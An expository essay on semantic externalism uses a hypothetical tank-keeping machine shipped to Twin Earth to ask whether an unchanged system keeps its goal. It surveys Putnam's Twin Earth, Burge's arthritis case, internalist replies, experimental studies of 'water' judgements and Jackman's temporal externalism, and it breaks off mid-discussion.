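# Semantic externalism and whether an unchanged mind keeps its goals when its world changes

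## The question and the terms it needs

Semantic externalism is the view that what a person's words, beliefs and desires are about depends partly on things outside that person: their physical surroundings, the community whose language they speak, and their history with both. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the best-known arguments for it in the 1970s. Putnam's argument concerned the meanings of words, and others soon extended it to thoughts. If the view is right, a change in the world around people might change their goals even if everything inside them stays the same.

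A simple hypothetical machine illustrates the problem. Engineers on Earth build a controller, the tank-keeper, and install it beside a large tank. It reads a float gauge and a few other sensors, opens a valve when the level drops and, if asked, reports its goal as "keep the tank full of water". One night, while the machine is off, someone ships it to another planet and wires it to a tank of the same make, without changing its circuits or code. The planet is Twin Earth, which Putnam (1975) invented in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Its rivers, lakes and tanks hold a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but is not H2O. Putnam shortened the liquid's long chemical formula to XYZ. The tank-keeper's sensors respond the same way to both liquids, so when the level drops, it opens the valve, lets in XYZ and reports that the tank is full of water.

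Whether the machine has succeeded depends on what its goal is now. If its goal still concerns water, a tank full of XYZ is a failure, and no reading will ever reveal it. If its goal now concerns XYZ, it has succeeded, but at a different job from the one its builders gave it. The goal may also have no determinate content, so that nothing settles whether it concerns water or XYZ, and then nothing settles whether the machine has succeeded. Any theory of what fixes content has to choose among these three answers.

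The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* lists a concept covering both liquids among the possible results of moving a human thinker in this way. A goal that either liquid would fulfil is still determinate, so it is not a fourth possibility. The tank-keeper either had that goal before the move and has kept it, or acquired it through the move and has a new goal.

The example assumes that the machine has a goal and asks which goal it is, though one may doubt that a gauge and a valve are enough for a goal. In one respect the machine is a cleaner case than a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that Putnam's example is flawed because human bodies are largely water, so nobody on Twin Earth could be an exact physical duplicate of anybody on Earth. The tank-keeper avoids this problem because it contains no water.

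### Content, vehicle and satisfaction

The content of a mental state is what the state is about. The content of a belief is what would make the belief true, and the content of a goal is what would fulfil the goal. Different kinds of state can have the same content, as when one person believes that it is raining and another hopes that it is. Arguments about the content of beliefs therefore bear on goals as well.

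The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a brain state or a pattern of charge in the tank-keeper's memory. As a rough comparison, the printed letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German, and inspecting the ink won't show which is meant. The tank-keeper's vehicles survive the journey intact by stipulation, but whether their content also survives is disputed.

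A goal's satisfaction condition is the state of the world that would fulfil it. On what *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) calls the standard view, all it takes to satisfy a desire is for the thing desired to be so, however the person feels. A fan who wants a team to win the World Cup gets what they want if the team wins, even if they never hear about it. A blindfolded person who wants chocolate cake may be pleased to eat something that tastes and smells exactly like it, but their desire is unmet because they did not eat chocolate cake.

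The tank-keeper's report of a full tank is like the blindfolded eater's pleasure. It shows what state the machine is in, but not whether its goal has been met. So the machine's smooth performance on Twin Earth is no evidence that it has come to want XYZ, because a machine that still wanted water would perform the same way.

The wording of a reported goal also needs care. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, describe Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no desire that a glass of spoiled milk would satisfy. They conclude that someone can want a thing without having a desire that just any version of it would satisfy. Farokhi Kakesh defends the standard view, which links a desire's satisfaction to its content, against a similar case. Jamie asks for a Persian rug, meaning one for the living room floor, and receives a wall hanging. Farokhi Kakesh attributes the problem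 to how people interpret Jamie's words, so the link survives. On either view, a short report can leave out part of what would count as success.

If the tank feeds a cooling system, "Keep the tank full of water" might likewise be shorthand for keeping it full of any liquid that cools. XYZ would then satisfy the goal, and there would be no puzzle. The puzzle arises only if the goal was about water in particular, at least while the machine was on Earth.

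### Externalism and internalism

Externalism about content is the view that the contents of at least some mental states depend partly on how the thinker is related to things outside. Internalists deny this and hold that two thinkers who are exactly alike inside must share all their contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* uses mosquito bites to explain the contrast. A surgeon could make a mark on the skin that matched a mosquito bite in every physical detail, but it would not be a mosquito bite, because no mosquito made it. Externalists think some mental states are like this, so that a desire is a desire for water partly because of the desirer's connection with water.

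Wide content is content that depends on a thinker's surroundings, community or history. Narrow content, if there is any, is content that two internally identical thinkers must share. It would be like a penny's shape, which an exact duplicate must have even if it is in a different pocket. Putnam used the same two terms for whole mental states. Being jealous of a particular person is a wide state in this sense, because it requires that person to exist.

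Externalists hold that the content of a mind's states can differ with its surroundings even when nothing inside the mind differs, and internalists deny this. Internalists still accept that the environment can affect a mind by changing what is inside it. If XYZ seeped into the tank-keeper's memory and corrupted it, so that the machine began to drain the tank instead of filling it, an internalist could agree that the new planet had changed the machine's goal.

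Externalism is a view about what makes a thought the thought it is, and it allows that thoughts are in the head. Similarly, a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still on the skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* uses this example, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, to distinguish what makes a state the state it is from where the state is located. The extended mind thesis is a separate claim that the vehicles of thought sometimes lie partly outside the body. A philosopher can hold either view without the other, and the tank-keeper case raises only the question about content.

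Externalism is contested. In a 2009 survey by PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward it, 20% favoured internalism, and the rest gave some other answer. Philosophers are still revising the Twin Earth argument. In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig (2025) argues that Burge's version fails but that a convincing one can be built from the same story. Gertler (2012) raises a more basic doubt in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, arguing that no way of drawing the line between inside and outside sorts the familiar theories correctly, and that philosophers would do better to take up more sharply defined questions. Gertler may be right about the debate in general, but for the tank-keeper the line can follow the casing, which makes it clear enough what it means for nothing inside to have changed.

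### A new mayor is not a new goal

Suppose a town clerk has the goal "obey the present mayor". Alvarez is mayor, so the clerk carries out Alvarez's orders. Then Brandt wins an election and becomes mayor, and the clerk carries out Brandt's orders instead. The clerk's behaviour has changed, but the content of the goal has not, because the goal was always to obey whoever held the office.

Philosophers of language distinguish an expression's extension, the set of things it is true of, from its intension, which is roughly the concept that goes with it. Putnam's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every animal that has one organ also has the other, the two phrases have the same extension but differ in meaning. In the mayor example, by contrast, one concept picks out different people at different times.

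The clerk may instead be devoted to Alvarez personally and have used "the present mayor" only as a convenient way to refer to her. Philosophers call a desire about a particular person or thing *de re*, and a desire whose content is given by the description itself *de dicto*. A clerk with the *de re* desire would go on obeying Alvarez after her defeat. A clerk with either desire could say "I want to obey the present mayor", and the two would act alike until the election.

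The tank-keeper's goal might resemble the first clerk's. If its content were "keep the tank full of whatever liquid runs in the local rivers", the journey to Twin Earth would be like the election. XYZ would now fulfil the goal, but the goal would be the same one the machine had on Earth. This differs from the case where a goal that used to be about water has come to be about XYZ, although an observer would see a tank full of XYZ and a report that all is well in both cases.

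We can tell them apart by asking what would fulfil the original goal after the move. The first clerk's goal already required obeying Brandt if Brandt won. Similarly, a goal about the local liquid already required XYZ if the machine was ever somewhere XYZ flows, whereas a goal about water required water wherever the machine went. If XYZ later counts as success for a machine that began with the goal about water, the goal's content must have changed.

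### Two ways of staying unchanged

"Unchanged" also has more than one meaning, and the difference is easy to miss because the usual stories are about people.

A system is strictly fixed if its experience leaves no lasting trace. The strictest version of the tank-keeper meets this definition. It takes a reading, moves the valve or leaves it in place, and does not store the reading. After ten years on Twin Earth, it is in the same condition as when it was new, apart from wear. A machine that logs its readings or adjusts its settings in response to them is not strictly fixed, even if no engineer ever modifies it.

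Slow switching is the standard story of a thinker who is moved without noticing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), someone carries Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps, and he wakes and takes up his usual activities, suspecting nothing. At first his word "water" still refers to the water of Earth. Externalists think it comes to refer to XYZ over time, because he gets into the habit of using the word around XYZ and talking about the stuff with the locals. In Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), the traveller acquires the new planet's concepts only by staying "long enough". Burge likewise holds that a sudden switch would not usually change contents at once, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*.

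Oscar's brain changes throughout this time, since each drink and each conversation can leave a memory. *Variations on Slow Switching* summarises a 1998 discussion by the philosopher Jane Heal, who imagines asking such a traveller in the first few days what he means by "water". He would point to a mixed set of samples, such as what he bathed in last week, what he skated on last winter and what is in this glass now. On Heal's reading of the externalist claim, the switch happens when a new set of remembered samples replaces the old one as the standard for what counts as "water". Oscar can acquire such samples, but the strictly fixed tank-keeper cannot, even if its sensors are in XYZ every day for a decade.

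Putnam's original story compares two people who are exactly alike inside but have lived on different planets, each among that planet's own liquid. Nobody in it changes planets. The slow-switching story follows one person who moves from one planet to the other and whose internal state changes. Both stories are about minds that learn and remember, so even someone who is sure what happens to Oscar needs a further argument before saying the same of a machine that retains nothing.

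### What an identical inner state leaves open

*Narrow Mental Content* suggests that most people who had never considered the matter would probably assume that all content is narrow. For goals, this means that an exact copy of the inner state has the same goal. If so, an engineer could confirm that the tank-keeper still had its old goal by checking that its memory was identical, bit for bit, before and after shipping.

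*Externalism About the Mind* states the externalist principle that some mental states will vary when the surroundings vary, even if everything inside the head is held fixed. The principle covers desires because a desire's content is part of what makes it the desire it is. A desire for water and a desire for XYZ are therefore different desires, however alike the states that carry them. If externalism is true of goals like the tank-keeper's, a perfect match in the engineer's comparison would show that the vehicle had survived, but would not by itself guarantee that the goal had.

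The goal need not have changed, because two things can both depend on something outside them and still be affected differently by a move. A sunburnt person who goes indoors is still sunburnt, because past exposure to the sun makes the burn a sunburn. A planet, another of the encyclopedia's examples, is a planet because it orbits a star, and without that orbit it would be some other kind of body. If the content of the tank-keeper's goal depends on what has already happened, as sunburn does, the goal can survive the journey. If it depends on a relation that has to continue, as being a planet does, shipping the machine may be enough to change the goal or leave it without a determinate content.

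## Twin Earth: how physical surroundings enter into content

Putnam set the Twin Earth story in about 1750, before chemists on either planet knew what their liquid was made of. Oscar lives on Earth, and an exact duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. Whatever Oscar believes about the liquid he calls "water", Twin Oscar believes about his, and their feelings and inner monologues match too. The date matters because most adults today have heard that water is H2O. A modern Oscar would think of his liquid as H2O and his twin would think of his as XYZ, so they would no longer be alike inside.

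The story is aimed at two traditional assumptions about meaning, which Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, sets side by side. One is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, so that two words with the same meaning must be true of the same things. The argument then runs as follows:

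1. If knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain inner state, two people in the same inner state give the word the same meaning.
2. If meaning determines extension, a word with the same meaning for both people is true of the same things for both.
3. Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same inner state.
4. Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and not of XYZ, while Twin Oscar's is true of XYZ and not of H2O.

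Anyone who accepts the last two claims has to give up one of the traditional assumptions. Putnam kept the idea that meaning determines extension and gave up the idea that inner state fixes meaning. He summarized this conclusion in the slogan "'meanings' just ain't in the head."

Perhaps "water" has one meaning on both planets and merely picks out different liquids. The word "I" seems to work this way. When Oscar and his twin each think "I have a headache", "I" picks out a different person for each, yet nobody concludes that they have different concepts of themselves. Putnam rejected this view of "water" with another example. Suppose people on Twin Earth start pronouncing their word "quaxel". A change of sound is not a change of meaning, so "water" and "quaxel" would have to mean the same thing while naming different liquids, which Putnam found hard to believe. The philosopher Colin McGinn,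 in *World and Head*, replies that Putnam overstated the conclusion, because a phrase like "that liquid" has one part of its meaning that the twins share and another that depends on what is in front of them. This is largely a dispute over what to call "meaning". Both sides can agree that the twins' words are true of different liquids, and what a goal's words are true of determines what would count as success.

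### Samples and "the same liquid"

In 1750 Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ "water", but Putnam argues that the word, as Oscar used it, was not true of XYZ. His argument starts from how people explain such words. Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water". The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, as long as the glass holds the usual stuff. If it turns out to hold gin, the speaker takes the explanation back.

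Two samples are the same liquid if they share the same important physical properties, and finding out whether they do may take a lot of research. An English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 was therefore making a mistake that chemists could correct in 1850. People learned more about water over that century, but the meaning of the word did not change.

Putnam summed this up by giving "water" a hidden indexical element. An indexical is a word such as "here" or "I", whose reference depends on who says it and where. "Water", on this account, is stuff that is the same liquid as the water around here. That phrase has two readings, and Putnam separates them by imagining the same speaker pointing at the same glass in different possible worlds:

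- World-relative: for every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample *in W*.
- Rigid: for every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample *in the actual world*.

On the world-relative reading, "water" has the same meaning in every world, and XYZ is water in a world where the glass holds XYZ. On the rigid reading, if the actual glass holds H2O, XYZ is not water in any world. Putnam chose the rigid reading. He took the word "rigid" from Saul Kripke, who used it for terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world. The world-relative reading resembles the clerk's goal of obeying whoever is mayor, while the rigid reading resembles devotion to Alvarez herself.

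On this account, such a word need not pick out a single hidden structure. "Jade," for example, refers to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Putnam thought that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would say that there were two kinds of water, and that if the samples had shared only their surface features, those features would have determined what counted as water. He also allowed that the "important" properties depend on people's interests, so someone using XYZ as water may reasonably call it water. The twins' words differ partly because the liquids differ and partly because speakers care about hidden structure.

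### From words to wants

McGinn, in 1977, and Burge, in "Other Bodies" (1982), extended Putnam's argument from words to thoughts. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* (Ball 2007) retells Burge's version, which is set when scientists on both planets know chemistry but many people don't. Oscar and Twin Oscar are among those who don't, and each sincerely says "Water is wet". Oscar believes that water is wet. It would be strange to credit Twin Oscar with the same belief, since nobody on Twin Earth has come across H2O or even thought of it. His belief is about the local liquid, XYZ. Burge concluded that the twins "are in no sense duplicates in their thoughts" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

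Burge denied that "water" has a hidden indexical element. If "water" worked like "I", the twins could share a thought and apply it to different things, as they do with "I have a headache". But when a traveller from Earth arrives on Twin Earth and says "it's cold here", she is immediately talking about Twin Earth. If she points at a lake and says "that's water", she is mistaken, which suggests that "water" does not change its reference with each new setting as "here" does.

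The same goes for desires. If Oscar's belief that his bottle contains water is about H2O, so is his desire that it contain water. Suppose each twin wants to leave a sealed bottle of water to his grandchildren. If Oscar's bottle contained XYZ, his desire would be unfulfilled, even if he and all his descendants were pleased with it. Twin Oscar's desire would likewise be unfulfilled if his bottle contained H2O.

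A factory on Earth and another on Twin Earth could build tank-keepers from the same drawings and install them beside local tanks. If the argument carries over to machines, the tank-keepers on Earth have a goal about water and those on Twin Earth have a goal about XYZ.

### What the argument would establish

If the argument works, two internally identical thinkers can differ in what they believe and want, and internalism is false. The argument does not show which external difference is responsible. Oscar and Twin Oscar differ in the liquid around them now, in every sample they have ever encountered, and in the people who taught them the word. Because each twin has spent his whole life in one place, the story does not separate these differences, so it does not settle what the shipped tank-keeper wants.

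The argument also does not show that a thinker must have met water to think about it. Ball points out that the story establishes only that Twin Oscar, in his particular circumstances, lacks the concept. Burge described a planet that philosophers call Dry Earth, where hydrogen and oxygen exist but have never combined. Its inhabitants share the illusion that a clear liquid fills their rivers and runs from their taps, and their chemists theorise that this liquid is H2O. Burge thought that these people have the concept of water, although their planet has none. If he is right, the absence of water from Twin Earth is not enough by itself to deprive the tank-keeper of a goal about water.

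### One concept for both liquids

Internalists can deny that the twins' words ever differed in meaning. In 1750 neither Oscar nor his twin would have turned down a glass of the other's liquid or called it by another name. Philosophers such as Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal have defended the natural conclusion that the twins share one broader concept, which is true of both H2O and XYZ. On this view, their desires also have the same content, and either liquid would satisfy either twin.

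Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, gives this reply its most careful defence, starting from another of Burge's examples. A man Farkas calls Sebastian sees small shadows on a surface and occasionally mistakes a crack for one. He never checks by touch and has no tendency to tell the two apart. In an alternative history, odd optical laws prevent visible shadows, and cracks cause all the same experiences. Burge held that Sebastian acquires the concept of a shadow in one history and the concept of a crack in the other. Farkas thinks he acquires the same concept in both, one that applies to shadows and cracks alike and that Segal had named "crackdow".

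If all the cracks you met while learning the word "crack" happened to be less than half a centimetre deep, hardly anyone would say that your word is true only of shallow cracks. You don't care about depth and wouldn't sort cracks by it. If every feature our samples happened to share entered into our concepts, we could all have concepts of young cracks or cold cracks without knowing it. Farkas concludes that a feature of the world shapes a concept only if it enters the thinker's perspective, meaning how things seem to them and which differences they treat as relevant. Farkas counts that perspective as internal because it depends only on the thinker's inner states.

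An externalist can reply that people treat hidden structure as relevant to what water is. Farkas agrees that many do, but argues that the example still fails. People in 1750 who had no idea what the "structure" of a liquid might be could not have settled in advance which differences would matter, so it is doubtful that their word had a determinate reference. Farkas thinks the best case for externalism involves people who understand molecular structure in general, don't yet know the structure of water, and intend "water" to refer to whatever has the same structure as *this*. Their words would be true of different liquids on the two planets. But Farkas thinks this supports externalism no more than the fact that "I" refers to a different person for each twin, since what "I" refers to depends on who each twin is and not on anything around them.

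The comparison with "I" is the weakest part of the argument. Oscar's "I" refers to Oscar whatever planet he grew up on, but "the liquid around me" refers to H2O or XYZ depending on which is around him. And if the twins' desires are for whatever has the same structure as *this*, a different liquid would fulfil each twin's desire, whether or not one calls the view externalism.

Farkas's objection is stronger for the tank-keeper. The machine reacts to the level of a liquid, has no tendency to distinguish H2O from XYZ, and contains nothing that treats hidden structure as important. In that respect it is much more like Sebastian than like someone who wonders what water is made of. If its goal excludes XYZ, something other than its own ways of sorting liquids has to explain why, such as its builders' intentions or the job it was designed to do.

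### Is ordinary water H2O?

Other critics have disputed the assumption that chemical composition determines what the everyday word "water" refers to. Noam Chomsky pointed out that when someone dips a tea bag into a cup of tap water, the cup contains tea. But if the water company filtered the supply through tea leaves, a chemically identical liquid could come out of the tap, and people would call it water.

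Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that participants in a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water to be 83% H2O. Yet most people would call salt water a kind of water and would not call tea one, so something besides the proportion of H2O must affect what people call water. An externalist can accept this, because mixtures are a different problem from Twin Earth. A liquid's source and use may determine how much tannin or salt it can contain and still be called water, but it does not follow that a liquid with no H2O could be water.

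The slogan "water is H2O" simplifies the chemistry. *Water is not H2O*, a philosophical paper that shares its title with Malt's, questions the assumption that the kinds ordinary speakers recognise correspond neatly to chemical kinds. *Externalism without Essentialism* uses this point against Putnam, who later distanced himself from Kripke's view that a natural kind has an essence it could not lack. The paper argues that externalism cannot support the conclusion that XYZ is not water without such an essence.

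Eddy Zemach objected in 1976 that pointing at samples could not have singled out H2O, especially before modern chemistry. D. H. Mellor added that scientists choose their specimens to fit what they already know, so the specimens can hardly have given the word its meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists responded by relying less on a supposed naming ceremony and allowing the meanings of such words to change.

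### What people say about XYZ

Philosophers long assumed that almost everyone would agree that XYZ is not water. Tobia and colleagues tested this with 600 people recruited online, 391 of whom passed two comprehension questions. Each person read about a Twin Earth version of water, gold or tigers that differed from ours in its deeper structure. In half the stories it looked and behaved the same as ours, and in the other half it did not. Participants then chose one of three statements: that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that it was water in one sense but in another sense "not truly water at all".

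| Story | Both, in different senses | Is a member of the kind | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Only a quarter of those who read Putnam's own case gave his answer without qualification. Most of the rest chose a mixed statement, that there is a sense in which XYZ is water and a sense in which it is not. In total, 79% accepted that XYZ is not water in at least one sense, and 75% that it is water in at least one sense. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For the lookalikes, the average was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and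 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it is not", both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Participants may have meant only that XYZ could loosely pass for water. Tobia and colleagues doubt this, because people give the same kind of answer about a mother who has no feelings for her children, and in that case they clearly think she is literally a mother in one sense.

Context also affected the answers. Of another 456 people, some read that a university had to provide students with water for a science practical, some read that a town had banned unapproved pools of water, and the rest read no background. Those who read about the town's ban were more willing to call XYZ water than those who read about the practical. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers found the same pattern when they asked 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, whether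 genetically modified fish were salmon.

These results fit the proposal of Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, that what a natural kind word refers to sometimes depends on its causal history and sometimes on a description, depending on the conversation. Later work has made this less certain. In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä reported three experiments in which appearance and underlying nature both affected judgements, which varied by degree with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. Haukioja and other colleagues tested the ambiguity proposal directly in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023). They gave 600 participants stories about lookalike substances, with three different sets of questions, and the answers did not match the proposal's predictions.

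Researchers also disagree about how much such judgements can reveal. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) argues that researchers should study how people use words, rather than their opinions about what words refer to. Even by that method, both description and causal history turned out to play a part in determining what the words refer to.

None of these studies can show what Oscar's word referred to in 1750, since most people could be wrong about that. But they weaken any argument that treats the verdict on XYZ as obvious. The effect of context also matters for goals. If the purpose of a request for water helps determine what counts as water, the case for a goal about H2O is stronger for a tank-keeper that supplies a chemistry laboratory than for one that fills a swimming pool, even if the two machines have the same circuits.

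## The arthritis case: how a community enters into content

Oscar and his twin grew up among different people as well as different liquids, so the Twin Earth story cannot show whether other people's use of a word matters on its own. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, kept the physical world the same and changed only what a person's community means by a word. He argued that this is enough to change what the person thinks.

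The argument has three steps. Burge gave his patient no name, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him Bert.

1. Bert has many beliefs about arthritis, most of them true. He has had it for years, it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and he thinks it better to have than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor explains that this cannot be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Bert is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
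2. Now suppose that Bert's life had gone exactly the same way up to the moment he spoke to the doctor, with the same ailments, the same sensations and the same words heard and spoken. The one difference is that doctors, dictionaries and well-informed lay people in his community apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. The encyclopedia calls this version of him Ernie.
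3. Ernie has no beliefs about arthritis. His word "arthritis" is true of a wider range of ailments than Bert's, he has no other word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see where he could have picked up the idea. When Bert says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is wrong. When Ernie makes the same sounds, he is right.

If the third step is correct, the two men believe different things although their bodies, sensations and dispositions to behave are the same. They also want different things. Suppose each wants to be rid of his "arthritis", and a drug cures his joints but not his thigh. Bert has got what he wanted, even if he doesn't realise it, but Ernie has not.

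Burge remarks that the patient could have dropped dead as soon as he voiced his fear. The difference between Bert and Ernie therefore doesn't depend on what the doctor goes on to teach Bert. It also can't depend on a trace the community has left on Bert, because Ernie carries exactly the same traces. The argument doesn't require a thinker to go on learning, so it is relevant to a strictly fixed system.

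Burge's argument also applies to far more than diseases. He thought he could have used a word for an artefact, a colour, a social role or an action instead. Putnam's argument relies on people caring about the hidden structure of a liquid, but Burge's needs only a word that someone uses without fully understanding it.

### Incomplete understanding and deference

Most people use many words they only partly understand. Burge wrote later that the idea for his 1979 paper came from noticing "how many words or concepts I went around using" without fully understanding them (quoted by Silva Filho in *Entendimento incompleto e racionalidade*). He came to see this as part of the human condition, at least in complex societies.

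Sakai's *Incomplete Understanding Without Analyticity* distinguishes incomplete understanding from two other kinds of error. Someone who says "arthritis" when they mean "arteritis" has made a linguistic error. Someone who knows which things people call sofas, but believes they are really religious objects, has an unusual theory about sofas. Bert has an imperfect grasp of what arthritis is, but he hasn't picked the wrong word or formed a theory to rival the doctor's.

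Putnam had already described the social arrangement that makes this possible, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people use the word "gold", but only a few need to know how to test for gold, and everyone else can rely on them. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still referred only to elms, because other speakers could tell the trees apart and he used the word as they did. On a planet where people had swapped the two words, an exact duplicate of Putnam would mean beeches by "elm".

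To rely on others in this way is to defer to them, and Burge held that Bert defers to his community about arthritis. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005) quotes the philosopher Jessica Brown's list of Burge's grounds. We readily say that a person believes they have arthritis in the thigh, even when we know they have the definition wrong. We treat such people as sharing a concept with those who understand it fully. And we each look to the community for the correct account of our concepts.

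### What did Bert believe?

The argument fails if Bert never had a false belief about arthritis. Critics have suggested other beliefs he might have had instead, such as that "arthritis" was the right name for the trouble in his thigh, which would make his mistake one about English. He may well have believed this, but he could also have had a false belief about his thigh. Burge's conclusion also does not rest on the mistaken belief alone. Bert believes that his father had arthritis and that stiffening joints are a symptom of it. Those beliefs are not about words, and Ernie lacks them too.

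Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal have raised a harder objection, that Bert has his own concept. Philosophers call this the concept of "tharthritis", a disease much like arthritis that can also occur in the thigh. On this view, as Jackman points out, Bert means tharthritis whichever community he lives in, so he was right about his thigh. Bach argued that Bert's odd inferences about the disease are evidence that his notion differs from the doctor's. Crane added that Bert and Ernie are disposed to behave in all the same ways, so their thoughts should have the same contents. Burge concedes that a person in Bert's position has "some other content that more or less captures his understanding". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, if so, there is little reason to credit Bert with the ordinary concept as well.

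Bert's response to the doctor is the best reason for doing so. Once corrected, he says that he used to believe, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh. If he had been thinking about tharthritis, his earlier belief was true, and he is now wrong about what he thought a minute ago. Henry Jackman argues in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that this mistake would be very hard to explain, since Bert has forgotten nothing and has no false beliefs about what is going on around him. People defer so often that they would make such mistakes all the time. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami answers that people who accept such a correction think they spoke in a way that made communication difficult, not that they believed something false. This fits some cases, but Bert came to the doctor worried about his leg, and he leaves thinking that he was wrong about it.

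Crane is right that Bert and Ernie have the same dispositions. But one of those dispositions is to accept correction from the people around them, and Bert's community would correct him by a different standard than Ernie's would.

### Which experts, and when?

Burge compared two communities, each with a settled use of "arthritis". A single community can also change its usage, and then someone who defers to it might be deferring to its past experts or its present ones.

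"Meat" once meant food in general. Suppose a jailer in those days promised to give every prisoner meat daily, and fed them bread and beans. The word later narrowed to animal flesh, but nobody would say the jailer had broken the promise, because what it required depended on how people used the word at the time. Similarly, a hermit who learned the word before it narrowed, and has spoken to nobody since, still seems to mean food in general by it. A villager who kept talking to the neighbours would have picked up the newer meaning from them.

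Even if the hermit would accept correction from present-day speakers on returning to the village, this may not mean that the hermit already defers to them, because the willingness may depend on not knowing that the word has changed. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes a similar case in which an American with only a rough idea of what "chicory" means goes to England, where the word means something else. She would let an English person correct her, but perhaps only because she doesn't know that the two countries use the word differently. Jackman concludes that her willingness is not enough to change her concept, though many conversations about chicory in England might be.

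The reason for a change in usage matters too. Jackman's 2005 paper contrasts pragmatic changes, which come from habit, fashion or convenience, with epistemic changes, which people make because they have learned something. When a brand name such as "zipper" becomes the general word for a fastener, nobody finds out that they were wrong about fasteners. When people stopped calling whales fish, they had discovered that whales have more in common with mammals. Speakers have no reason to revise their old beliefs after a pragmatic change, but they will often accept that an epistemic change shows an earlier belief was false. According to Jackman, most deference to experts is epistemic, because we defer to what experts know about the world and not to how they talk.

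A community can also die out. If Bert deferred only to living experts, and every doctor who could have corrected him were dead, his belief would either take its content from his own imperfect understanding or lose its determinate content. It is more plausible that he would still have beliefs about arthritis, just as people today can use the name "Thales" to refer to Thales although everyone who knew him died long ago. But dead experts can fix the content of a belief only if their usage was settled while they were alive.

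### Temporal externalism

Temporal externalism is the view that what people mean or think at one time can depend partly on how they or their community use words later. The standard example comes from the philosopher Mark Wilson (1982), who did not endorse the view. Jackman (1999) adapts the example in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* to defend temporal externalism.

On a remote island, all the birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. Nothing in their usage favours "bird" over "flying thing" as the word's meaning. Then an islander called Edwin sees aeroplanes overhead and naturally calls them aves. When one lands, he sees that it isn't alive and concludes that not all aves are living things. From then on, "ave" clearly means "flying thing".

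If Edwin had first come across the planes on the ground, he would have said just as naturally that they were not aves. When he saw one take off, he would have concluded that some things that fly are not aves, and "ave" would clearly have meant "bird". Either way, he would think that he had meant the same thing all along and had learned that one of his old beliefs was false. Jackman thinks we should agree with Edwin, which means that what Edwin meant before the planes arrived depends on where he first saw one.

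Jackman's other example comes from zoology. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya, and a few years later they introduced "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe. Zoologists later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi River and belong to one species. If explorers had reached the Zambezi before Zimbabwe, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. Only the Kenyan animals have striped feet, so on Jackman's view, someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet said something true, but the same utterance would have been false if explorers had reached the Zambezi first.

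The argument for the view starts from the idea that using a word means taking part in a practice that extends over time. Externalists already allow a community's past usage to help fix what its members mean now. But today's usage will soon be past usage too, and Jackman finds it arbitrary to say the practice always ends with the latest utterance.

Jackman limits how far later usage can determine what a word meant earlier. A community may have several ways of making its use of a word consistent, and he counts one as accessible if it keeps enough of the community's firmly held beliefs and applications and no alternative keeps significantly more. If later usage settles on an accessible option, the word had that meaning all along. Otherwise its meaning has changed. English speakers once used "girl" for boys too, and Jackman does not think they were mistaken, because the modern meaning was not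 accessible from their usage.

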